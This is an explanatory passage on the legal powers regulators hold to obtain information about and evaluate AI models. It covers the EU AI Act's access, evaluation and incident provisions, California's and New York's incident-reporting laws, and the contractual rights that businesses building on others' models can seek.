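The strongest relevant power in the EU AI Act belongs to the European Commission. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when that information isn't enough. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or log-probabilities, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover scoring, a sampling plan or a secure environment. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

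Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, national authorities will have separate powers over those systems, which include some used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 74 gives them access to documentation and training data, and to source code if testing has proved insufficient. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That would preserve the system as it was when it failed, which is what an investigator most needs, but a shop's refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

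US state laws focus on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. The 15-day report must describe the incident but doesn't have to include a failure probability or the number of runs behind one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for similar reports. Neither law appears to give outside auditors a right to a model's weights or log-probabilities.

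None of these provisions lets a customer, a shop or an independent researcher require a provider to score a transcript. A business that builds on someone else's model can still ask for that right in its contract, along with a promise to keep old versions available for a fixed period after an incident.
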